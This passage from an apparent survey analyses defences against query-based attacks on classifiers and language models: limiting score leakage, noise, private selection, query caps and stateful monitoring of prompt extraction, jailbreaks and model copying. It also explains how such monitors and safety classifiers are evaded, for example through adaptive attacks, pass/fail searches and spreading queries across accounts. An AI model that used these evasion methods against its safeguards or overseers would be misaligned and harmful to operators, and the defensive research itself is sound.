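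An operator who withholds one field also has to check whether the others reveal the same information. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models. Hiding the number of reasoning tokens cut near-verbatim recovery of the models' hidden reasoning from 46.0% to 14.7% of cases, but attackers who retuned their method using estimates from billing totals raised it to 30.3%. A judge's written comments can similarly reveal score differences that rounding hides, for example by calling one draft "slightly stronger" than the last. Kaneko and Baldwin also mention response times as a signal that can speed up attacks.

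### Delayed and batched answers

A delay alone slows an attack without changing the number of queries it needs. Batching does more. If the operator answers a whole batch at once, the attacker can't use one answer to choose the next query in that batch. With B comparisons in a batch, bisection can divide the remaining range into only B + 1 parts. Finding a number between −100 and 100 to within 0.01 then takes:

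| Batches | Comparisons per batch | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 2 | 141 | 282 |
| 1 | 19,999 | 19,999 |

Some attacks work just as well when scores are released in batches. The boosting attack on a leaderboard, for example, submits all its random lists before it uses any of the scores, so it needs only one batch and a final submission.

Kaneko and Baldwin's non-adaptive attack needed many queries, which suggests that withholding feedback during a search hinders attackers a lot. But that attack, simple paraphrasing, was also weaker in other ways, and they did not test an adaptive attack with delayed answers.

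### Fresh and fixed noise

An operator can add random errors to the answers. If the errors are drawn independently each time, an attacker can repeat the question and take the majority answer. When each comparison is right 75% of the time, the majority of 15 repeats is right 98% of the time. At 60%, the attacker needs about 100 repeats to reach the same accuracy. An honest user who asks only once gets the full error rate.

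The attacker often doesn't need to repeat comparisons. Suppose good edits improve a draft as much as bad edits harm it. If half of all edits help, comparisons that are right 75% of the time only double the number of queries she needs. If only one edit in 20 helps, relying on a single comparison per edit would make the draft worse on average. With 15 comparisons per edit, the draft improves again, but she uses about 23 times as many queries as she would with perfect comparisons. She could use fewer by dropping an edit as soon as the first few answers go against it.

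Adding noise before rounding can undo the rounding. Rounded to the nearest ten, a score of 74 becomes 70. If the operator first adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, the result is sometimes 60 or 80, and the average is almost exactly 74. Averaging about 130 repeats would estimate the score with a standard error of half a point. An operator who wants both should round first and then add the noise.

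The alternative to fresh noise, which changes with every query, is fixed noise, which the system calculates from the input so that the same input always gets the same error. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds against model copying, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on its scores. She can then query the copy privately and without limit. The model in the test classified small photos into 100 classes. With fresh noise, the copy's accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker sent each photo once and 60.4% when she sent it 16 times, almost the same as the 60.5% she got with no noise. With fixed noise, the copy's accuracy was 50.3% when she sent each photo 16 times.

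Fixed noise doesn't stop an attacker who uses near-duplicate inputs. The attacker can change a comma or a few pixels, get a new error each time, and average the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report testing it.

Fixed noise can help a contestant, because she can try many small variants and keep the one with the luckiest score, which will be the same if the variant is graded again. The operator can prevent this by adding noise only to practice feedback and basing the final grade on a score without noise.

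### Differentially private selection

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an answer can reveal about any one record in a dataset. A randomised system is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible answers:

P(answer in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S, given D′)

With a small ε, no single record affects the answer much. On a leaderboard, a record could be one hidden label. On a site that ranks models by votes, it could be one person's vote.

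The exponential mechanism is a private way to choose between candidates. It picks candidate i with a probability proportional to exp(ε·uᵢ/(2Δ)), where uᵢ is the candidate's score and Δ is the most that one record can change any score. If the score is the number of correct labels, Δ is 1. With two candidates and ε = 0.1:

| Lead in correct labels | Chance that the better candidate wins |
|---|---|
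| 1 | 51.2% |
| 20 | 73.1% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

A developer whose model is 100 labels better nearly always gets the right answer, while an attacker who changes one label at a time gets an answer only slightly more reliable than a coin flip. The attacker would need about 6,700 repeats to be 98% sure about that label.

Report-noisy-max achieves a similar result by adding independent noise to every score and releasing only the name of the candidate with the highest total. Laplace noise with scale 2Δ/ε makes the choice ε-differentially private. Gumbel noise of the same scale gives each candidate exactly the same probability of winning as the exponential mechanism does. The guarantee covers only the winner's name, and publishing the noisy scores would reveal more.

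Each further query weakens the guarantee. In the simplest analysis, k queries turn ε into kε. At ε = 0.1, 400 queries bring the total to 40, and since e^40 is more than 10^17, the bound is too loose to offer any protection. A tighter analysis, which allows a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails, still gives a total of about 15. To keep the total at 1 under the simple rule, the operator would have to set ε to 0.0025 per answer. A candidate with 100 more correct labels would then win only 53% of the time. Private selection is therefore useful only with a tight limit on queries.

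It also works better against some attacks than others. In the boosting attack on a test with 4,000 labels, two random lists typically differ by about 36 correct answers. At ε = 0.1, a comparison between lists that far apart is right about 86% of the time.

Differential privacy protects individual records, but it doesn't hide general patterns. If a judge learned from thousands of examples to prefer long essays, no single example is responsible, and an attacker can still discover the preference. The method is therefore much better suited to protecting hidden labels and votes than to hiding a judge's biases.

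### Dashed Line Defense

An operator can distort scores systematically instead of adding noise. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) does this for image classifiers. Attackers usually track the margin, which is the original label's score minus the highest other score, and keep changes that shrink it. The label changes when the margin falls below zero.

The defence leaves the label alone but displays a false margin. It divides the range of margins into blocks of length 6, and each block into 50 strips. In every other strip, the displayed margin falls when the true margin falls. In the strips between them, it rises. With the paper's settings, a search might go like this:

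| Candidate | True margin | Displayed margin | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.9 | 3.83 | |
| First edit | 2.8 | 0.96 | Keeps a real improvement |
| Second edit | 2.5 | 3.55 | Rejects a real improvement |
| Third edit | 4.0 | 0.60 | Keeps a change that sets her back |

Fu and colleagues tested three classifiers on 1,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They used Square Attack, the method that Zhang and colleagues adapted for comparisons, with up to 2,500 queries per photo. They also wrote three adaptive versions. One reversed direction whenever it stalled, and the other two sometimes accepted a worse result to escape a trap. The table shows the share of photos that the least robust classifier still labelled correctly:

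| Defence | Ordinary attack | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| AAA-linear, an older defence | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA-sine, its revised version | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The results for AAA show why defenses should be tested against adaptive attackers. Within each block, the margin that AAA-linear displays moves in the opposite direction to the true margin, so an attacker can defeat it by reversing the search direction.

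Dashed Line Defense does not reduce accuracy, because it never changes the label. But it distorts the scores, which can mislead users who rely on them. A true margin of 2.8 means that the top label is about 16 times as likely as the next, but the displayed margin of 0.96 implies that it is less than three times as likely.

The formula protects the true margin only if its settings stay secret, a serious weakness that none of the four attacks exploited. Within each block, one kind of strip always displays a value in the bottom 30% and the other a value in the top 70%, so an attacker who knows the settings can tell which kind she is looking at and calculate the true margin. In the example, 0.96 is below 1.8 (30% of 6), so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8.

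### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that chooses the distortion separately for each image. It uses the classifier's own gradients to work out which changes would help an attacker, then adjusts the returned probabilities to steer the attacker towards different changes while keeping the top label.

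They tested it on 1,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. An attack succeeded if it changed the label within 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. On ImageNet, with the ViT-B/16 classifier, it cut the rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, although AAA-sine did better, cutting it to 26.7%.

Accuracy didn't fall, but each answer took about 15% longer to compute. The defence also distorted the probabilities about twice as much as AAA. On ImageNet, it moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability between classes.

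The adaptive tests are less convincing than the main results. In one, the attacker averaged 10 repeats of each query, which wastes queries against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same query. In the other, the attacker reversed direction when progress stalled. On ViT-B/16, these adaptive attacks succeeded 24.0% and 30.1% of the time, less often than the ordinary attack (33.8%).

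Misdirection also seems to be only part of the explanation. On CIFAR-10, the false direction was on average 25° to 28° away from the true one, and an attacker following it would still make roughly 90% of her normal progress. The Square Attacks that succeeded took only 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence, which suggests that most searches either succeeded almost at once or got stuck. Javeri and colleagues did not test an attack that sometimes accepts worse results to get unstuck, which was the hardest kind for Dashed Line Defense to stop.

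### Caliber and model copying

Caliber adds normally distributed noise to a model's logits, but only for accounts the operator already suspects. Its main contribution is a method for calculating how much noise to add, given the model's typical margin and the accuracy the operator wants a suspect account to keep. On eight language models answering multiple-choice questions, the resulting accuracy was within 3.4% of the target.

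In the main copying test, Wang and colleagues set the noise so that an image classifier would keep 75% of its accuracy, which fell from 64.0% to 47.2%. Three copies trained on the noisy scores reached between 49% and 52%, down from about 60% without noise, so they were more accurate than the service they copied. Training on many images averages out some of the noise, even when the attacker sends each image only once.

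They also trained three smaller language models on a larger model's answers to 12,042 questions. Without the defence, copying improved the smaller models by 3.1 to 7.0 percentage points. With the defence at its 75% setting, one improved by 2.3 points and the other two got slightly worse.

The noise makes the service much less reliable for users whom the operator wrongly suspects, since at the same setting it changed the top answer on 39% of the multiple-choice questions. Showing only labels wouldn't remove the threat, because, as Plaud and colleagues note, researchers have copied classifiers from predicted labels alone. When Caliber's noise changed some of those labels, taking a majority vote over 64 repeats of each image recovered much of the copy's lost accuracy, raising it from 44.9% to 56.0%.

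Caliber's results may not hold for other copying methods, because Wang and colleagues used one standard method throughout. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested ten defences against six ways of copying language models and found that a defence's effectiveness depended on the attack. Caliber's tests also didn't cover attackers who search for a single input that fools the model.

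### What may not carry over to language models

Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion both distort scores while preserving the label, and their tests covered only image classifiers. A pairwise judge returns only a label, so an operator could mislead an attacker only by giving false verdicts. Fu and colleagues say their defence makes no difference against attacks that use labels alone.

Text also differs from images in ways that affect both methods. Gradient confusion relies on small, continuous changes to the input, but words don't change continuously. The proof behind Dashed Line Defense assumes that each step changes the scores only slightly, but rewriting one sentence could move a judge's score across a whole block.

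Distorting the score isn't practical when users want the score itself. An essay grader can't show students false grades to confuse the few who are gaming it. Among language models, decision models such as those in *JevBreak* are the closest match because they return probabilities for fixed options. But operators use those probabilities to decide which cases a person should review, so distorting them could send the wrong cases to review.

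### Training models to refuse comparisons

A chatbot could refuse to say which of two inputs is closer to an attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to do this but did not test it. Their best evidence is GPT-4o mini's refusals in the jailbreak test, which didn't extend to prompt injection.

Their image tests give an idea of how much refusal could prevent. The table shows how often the target failed to recognise the object:

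| Target | Images made on open models | After refinement with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Refusing to make comparisons would have barely protected GPT-4o mini, because the attack worked without them. For Claude Opus 4, refusing might have halved the attack's success rate. That may overstate the protection, since part of the attack's gain could have come from having up to 1,000 more attempts. The attacker could also get comparisons from another model.

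A model would have trouble recognising which comparison requests it should refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that models often refused to rate a jailbreak attempt but usually treated a comparison as harmless. In almost every conversation, it is harmless to ask which photo is less likely to show a dog. A moderator may need to know which of two messages is more abusive, and a security tester may need to compare two attacks.

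According to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), safety training already makes models refuse some harmless requests. Even a low error rate would block many honest requests here. Suppose one comparison in 10,000 is part of an attack, and the model refuses 95% of attack requests and 1% of honest ones. It would then refuse about 105 honest requests for each attack request it refuses.

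A refusal can also leak information. If a model refuses to compare one pair but accepts it after an edit, the attacker learns that the edit made the text look less harmful. Judges and reward models can't use refusal as a defence, because their job is to compare.

### From most to least leakage

The order below is for an attacker who makes small edits, supplies all the candidates and can send the same number of queries in each case:

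| Design | What she loses compared with the row above | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | | |
| Ranking | Distances between candidates | Experiment, which found almost no loss |
| Winner only | The order of the losers | Experiment |
| Pairwise comparison | All but one rival per answer | Calculation |
| Coarsely rounded score | Most gains smaller than a rounding step | Experiment on one vision model |
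| Improvement-only release, with a margin as wide as the rounding step | News of changes that don't set a record | Reasoning, since experiments compared it only with full scores |
| Pass/fail answer | A reference that rises with her best candidate | Reasoning, since experiments compared it only with scores |
| Pass/fail answers in a single batch | The chance to adapt | Reasoning |
| No result | All feedback from the target | True by definition |

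A finely rounded score is among the designs that leak most, since two decimals were enough to guide the attack on gpt-6-luna. Private selection and fixed noise have no single rank, because their protection depends on how many queries or near-duplicates the operator accepts.

The middle of the order is the least certain, and it changes with the attack. In the boosting attack, random lists rarely beat the previous best score, so improvement-only release leaks much less than a pass/fail answer with its threshold at 50%. For hill climbing with a narrow margin, improvement-only release is almost as useful to the attacker as a pairwise comparison, because the attacker can learn from it which edits to keep.

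## Limits on queries and monitoring of query sequences

An operator can limit how many answers an attacker gets, as well as how much each answer leaks. The right limit depends on the kind of answer. A cap of 1,000 queries stops a search that needs 100,000 but not one that needs 80. Most of the comparison-guided jailbreaks described earlier averaged fewer than 35 queries.

Suppose again that one candidate in a million works, and that the operator wants to keep the attacker's chance of finding it at or below 1%. If each answer only shows whether one candidate passes, the operator can allow 10,000 answers. Other kinds of answers can give information about many candidates at once. If each has m possible values, L answers can produce at most m^L different histories. The attacker makes one final choice for each history, so her chance of success is at most m^L in a million.

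| Kind of answer | Most answers that guarantee a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail test of one candidate | 10,000 |
| Pairwise comparison | 13 |
| Best-of-8 choice | 4 |
| Score from 0 to 100 with two decimals | 0 |
| Full ranking of 8 | 0 |

This is the worst case, and real searches need many more answers. An operator could set a more practical limit by running known attacks and counting their queries, although a later attack may need fewer.

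An attacker can get around daily or per-account limits by waiting or by using more accounts. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, an attacker with 10 accounts gets 300,000 answers in a month. An essay grader can instead set a limit per assignment, for example by giving each student three practice scores. A general chatbot has no comparable unit, and some honest users, such as chemists searching for molecules, need thousands of answers.

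In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) got past two companies' safety classifiers using only pass/fail answers. This took 660,000 to 800,000 queries, costing a few hundred dollars, from accounts exempt from bans. They recommend monitoring queries in batches.

### When a flag costs more than a query

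On a site that moderates uploads, a failed attempt can also count as a violation by the account that sent it. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore proposed measuring an attack by this cost:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

The cost of an attack can be modelled as c₀ × Q_total + c_flagged × Q_flagged, where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the system flags as bad, c₀ is the cost of each query, and c_flagged is the added cost of each flag. An estimate based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter is that a flag costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query. Facebook, for example, let users upload 1,000 photos to an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

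Earlier attacks had tried to minimise only the total. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of them on an image classifier, 50% to 84% of the queries drew flags. They then designed versions that send more harmless queries in order to draw fewer flags. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the median counts were:

| | Ordinary attack | Version that avoids flags |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 225 | 311 |
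| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Accounts needed, at seven flags each | 25 | 12 |

A cap of 250 queries would typically stop only the second attack, while a cap on flags would hinder the first attack more, so an operator needs to count both queries and flags. The numbers of accounts were calculated rather than observed, because the detector's customers are expected to send images that get flagged and aren't penalised for it.

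For attacks that limited the total change to an image rather than the largest change to any pixel, the versions with the fewest flags needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries overall. These versions are worthwhile only if a flag is roughly 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as a query. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the approach to any relative weighting of flags and queries.

Counting flagged queries works only when a failed attempt looks suspicious on its own. A contestant who keeps resubmitting an essay breaks no rule with any single draft, and chatbots usually treat a request to compare two inputs as harmless. In those cases, the evidence that someone is searching for a successful input is in the sequence of queries.

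### Monitoring sequences of images

A search by small edits produces many near-copies of the same input. Stateful monitoring looks for them by comparing each query with earlier ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced this defence for image classifiers. Their monitor works as follows:

1. A small neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers.
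2. The monitor stores these numbers in a temporary history for the account.
3. For each new image, it calculates the average distance to the 50 closest images in the history.
4. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator cancels the account and clears its history.

The monitor's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order. Two existing attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 detections in 14,720 queries and the other 6,377 in 325,200. Since the attacker loses an account with each detection, a single success would take hundreds or thousands of accounts.

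Both results amount to one detection per 51 queries. That is about as fast as this monitor can react, because it needs 50 earlier images for comparison. An attacker whose search takes fewer than 50 queries would finish before the monitor could flag her.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) closed much of this gap. Its monitor stores fingerprints of images from all accounts together, so opening a new account doesn't erase an attacker's history. It rejects near-copies instead of banning their senders. It detected most attacks after two to six queries, and none succeeded when it rejected every query it detected. The operator clears the stored fingerprints every day or two to save space. An attacker could wait for each reset, but Blacklight's developers estimated that the fastest attack would then take about three years (cited in Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023, *Stateful Defenses for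 Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*).

However, a rejection is also a pass/fail answer. Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker can use rejections to learn how a monitor measures similarity. Their adaptive attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against four monitors, including Blacklight, which had stopped nearly all earlier attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account. The delay is meant to keep the attacker from learning which query was detected, but it also gives her a few more answers.

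### From images to text

Two prompts can express the same request in entirely different words, so a monitor for language models has to compare their meanings. It usually does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

Honest users also send many similar texts. A teacher may submit 30 essays with the same instructions, and a developer may revise one prompt all afternoon. A text monitor therefore has to find similar queries and also determine whether they are part of an attack. Image monitors have a milder version of this problem. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that they may flag a run of stills from a security camera.

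AdvGuard, which Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, tries to detect attempts to extract a chatbot's system prompt by monitoring the sequence of queries in a session. A classifier first checks each query by itself. If the query passes, AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier query in the session, if the two are similar enough. Repeated rewordings of one request therefore form a large group of linked queries. When a group is unusually large and tightly linked, a second classifier examines the pattern of links and decides whether to block the rest of the session.

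The researchers tested AdvGuard by mixing queries from four families of attack into five collections of harmless ones, including maths problems, film reviews and general instructions. Attack queries made up 10% of the traffic. AdvGuard detected 91.1% to 100% of them and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless queries. It detected at least 94% of the queries from LeakAgent, an attack that trains a language model to extract prompts. Two filters that check queries one at a time detected about 35% and 71%.

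The reported F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, look too high. In one test, AdvGuard caught 99.95% of attack queries and flagged 3.4% of harmless ones. With nine harmless queries for every attack query, those rates give an F1 of about 87%, but the paper reports 98.1%. The detection and false-alarm rates are safer to rely on.

Unrelated maths problems are also easy to tell apart from a persistent attack. On real conversations, which are a harder test, AdvGuard caught every attack query and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of other queries. Its first classifier alone caught only 69% of attack queries on similar traffic, which is good evidence that the query history helps.

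The history becomes useful only once a group has 30 queries. Before that, AdvGuard relies on the first classifier, which did better in a separate test on other collections of attack prompts, where it caught at least 95%. A short search still has a fair chance of finishing before its group reaches 30 queries.

Nayan and colleagues also tested AdvGuard against PLeak and LeakAgent while these attacks adapted to the chatbot's replies. Across four small, old models with no defence, the attacks exactly recovered 73–95% of the system prompts. AdvGuard reduced this to at most 1%. It also reduced the share of prompts recovered in full, possibly with other text around them, from 74–98% to 1–9%. PromptKeeper, a defence that checks replies for leaks, kept this share to 3% or less, but it needs control over how the model generates replies, while AdvGuard uses only the queries.

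These attacks respond to refusals, but they weren't built to get around AdvGuard. The tests also leave out attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

### Monitoring across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for attackers who spread their work across accounts. In the main test, a language model split a hacking task into harmless-looking pieces and gave each piece to a separate account. The monitor scores every request, then groups similar requests from all accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, another language model reads them together.

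The researchers hid these attacks in ordinary traffic and compared their monitor with one that reads each conversation separately. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests:

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
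| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |

Monitoring across accounts helped in both cases and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. But both monitors caught fewer attacks when there were more harmless conversations per attack, and a popular service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack.

The monitor also caught people who tried variants of the same jailbreak from different accounts, a pattern closer to the searches in the earlier sections. However, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of monitoring does not stop a determined iterative attacker.

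Honest users who behave like attackers limit what any query monitor can achieve. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies groups of accounts that work together to copy a model. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the copiers is active in a share π of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. The monitor can then catch the copiers in at most α/π of weeks. For example, if π is 20% and α is 1%, it can catch them in at most 5% of weeks.

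Such an honest group might be a company testing a model from several accounts. Khilar simulated groups running a public maths test from three or ten accounts, and they set off the monitor in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as real copying did. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) also considers cases where a monitor receives the same traffic whether the accounts belong to one coalition or to independent users.

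In a final test on 17 weeks of real chat logs, Khilar's monitors detected simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Those campaigns controlled a large share of the accounts, between 14% and 50% in the earlier tests. When campaigns controlled 2.5% of accounts or fewer, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use.

### Stored data, privacy and false bans

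A monitor needs a record of what people sent. Keeping only encodings or fingerprints, as the image monitors do, takes less space than keeping the originals and exposes less if someone steals the records. But a language model can't determine the purpose of a group of queries from their fingerprints, so Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps the text of suspicious conversations and reads conversations from different users together.

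A shared store can also reveal one user's activity to another. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this leak in monitors that reject near-copies. To find out whether another user has sent a particular image, someone can upload the same image and see whether the monitor rejects it. Separate histories for each account prevent this, but they don't protect against an attacker with many accounts.

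Heavy users are more likely to be flagged by mistake. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate in Chen and colleagues' design, an honest customer who sent 1,000 unrelated images would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. Cancelling accounts at the first flag would therefore shut out many of the busiest honest customers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

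The operator also has to decide what to do after an alarm. Rejecting a query harms an honest user less than banning them, but it gives an attacker immediate feedback. Khilar recommends human review. In the earlier tests, after one monitor caught a campaign, 94% to 100% of the accounts it singled out belonged to that campaign, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. A reviewer could start with those accounts but would still need to find the rest. An automated search that needs only 80 queries could also finish before anyone reviews it.
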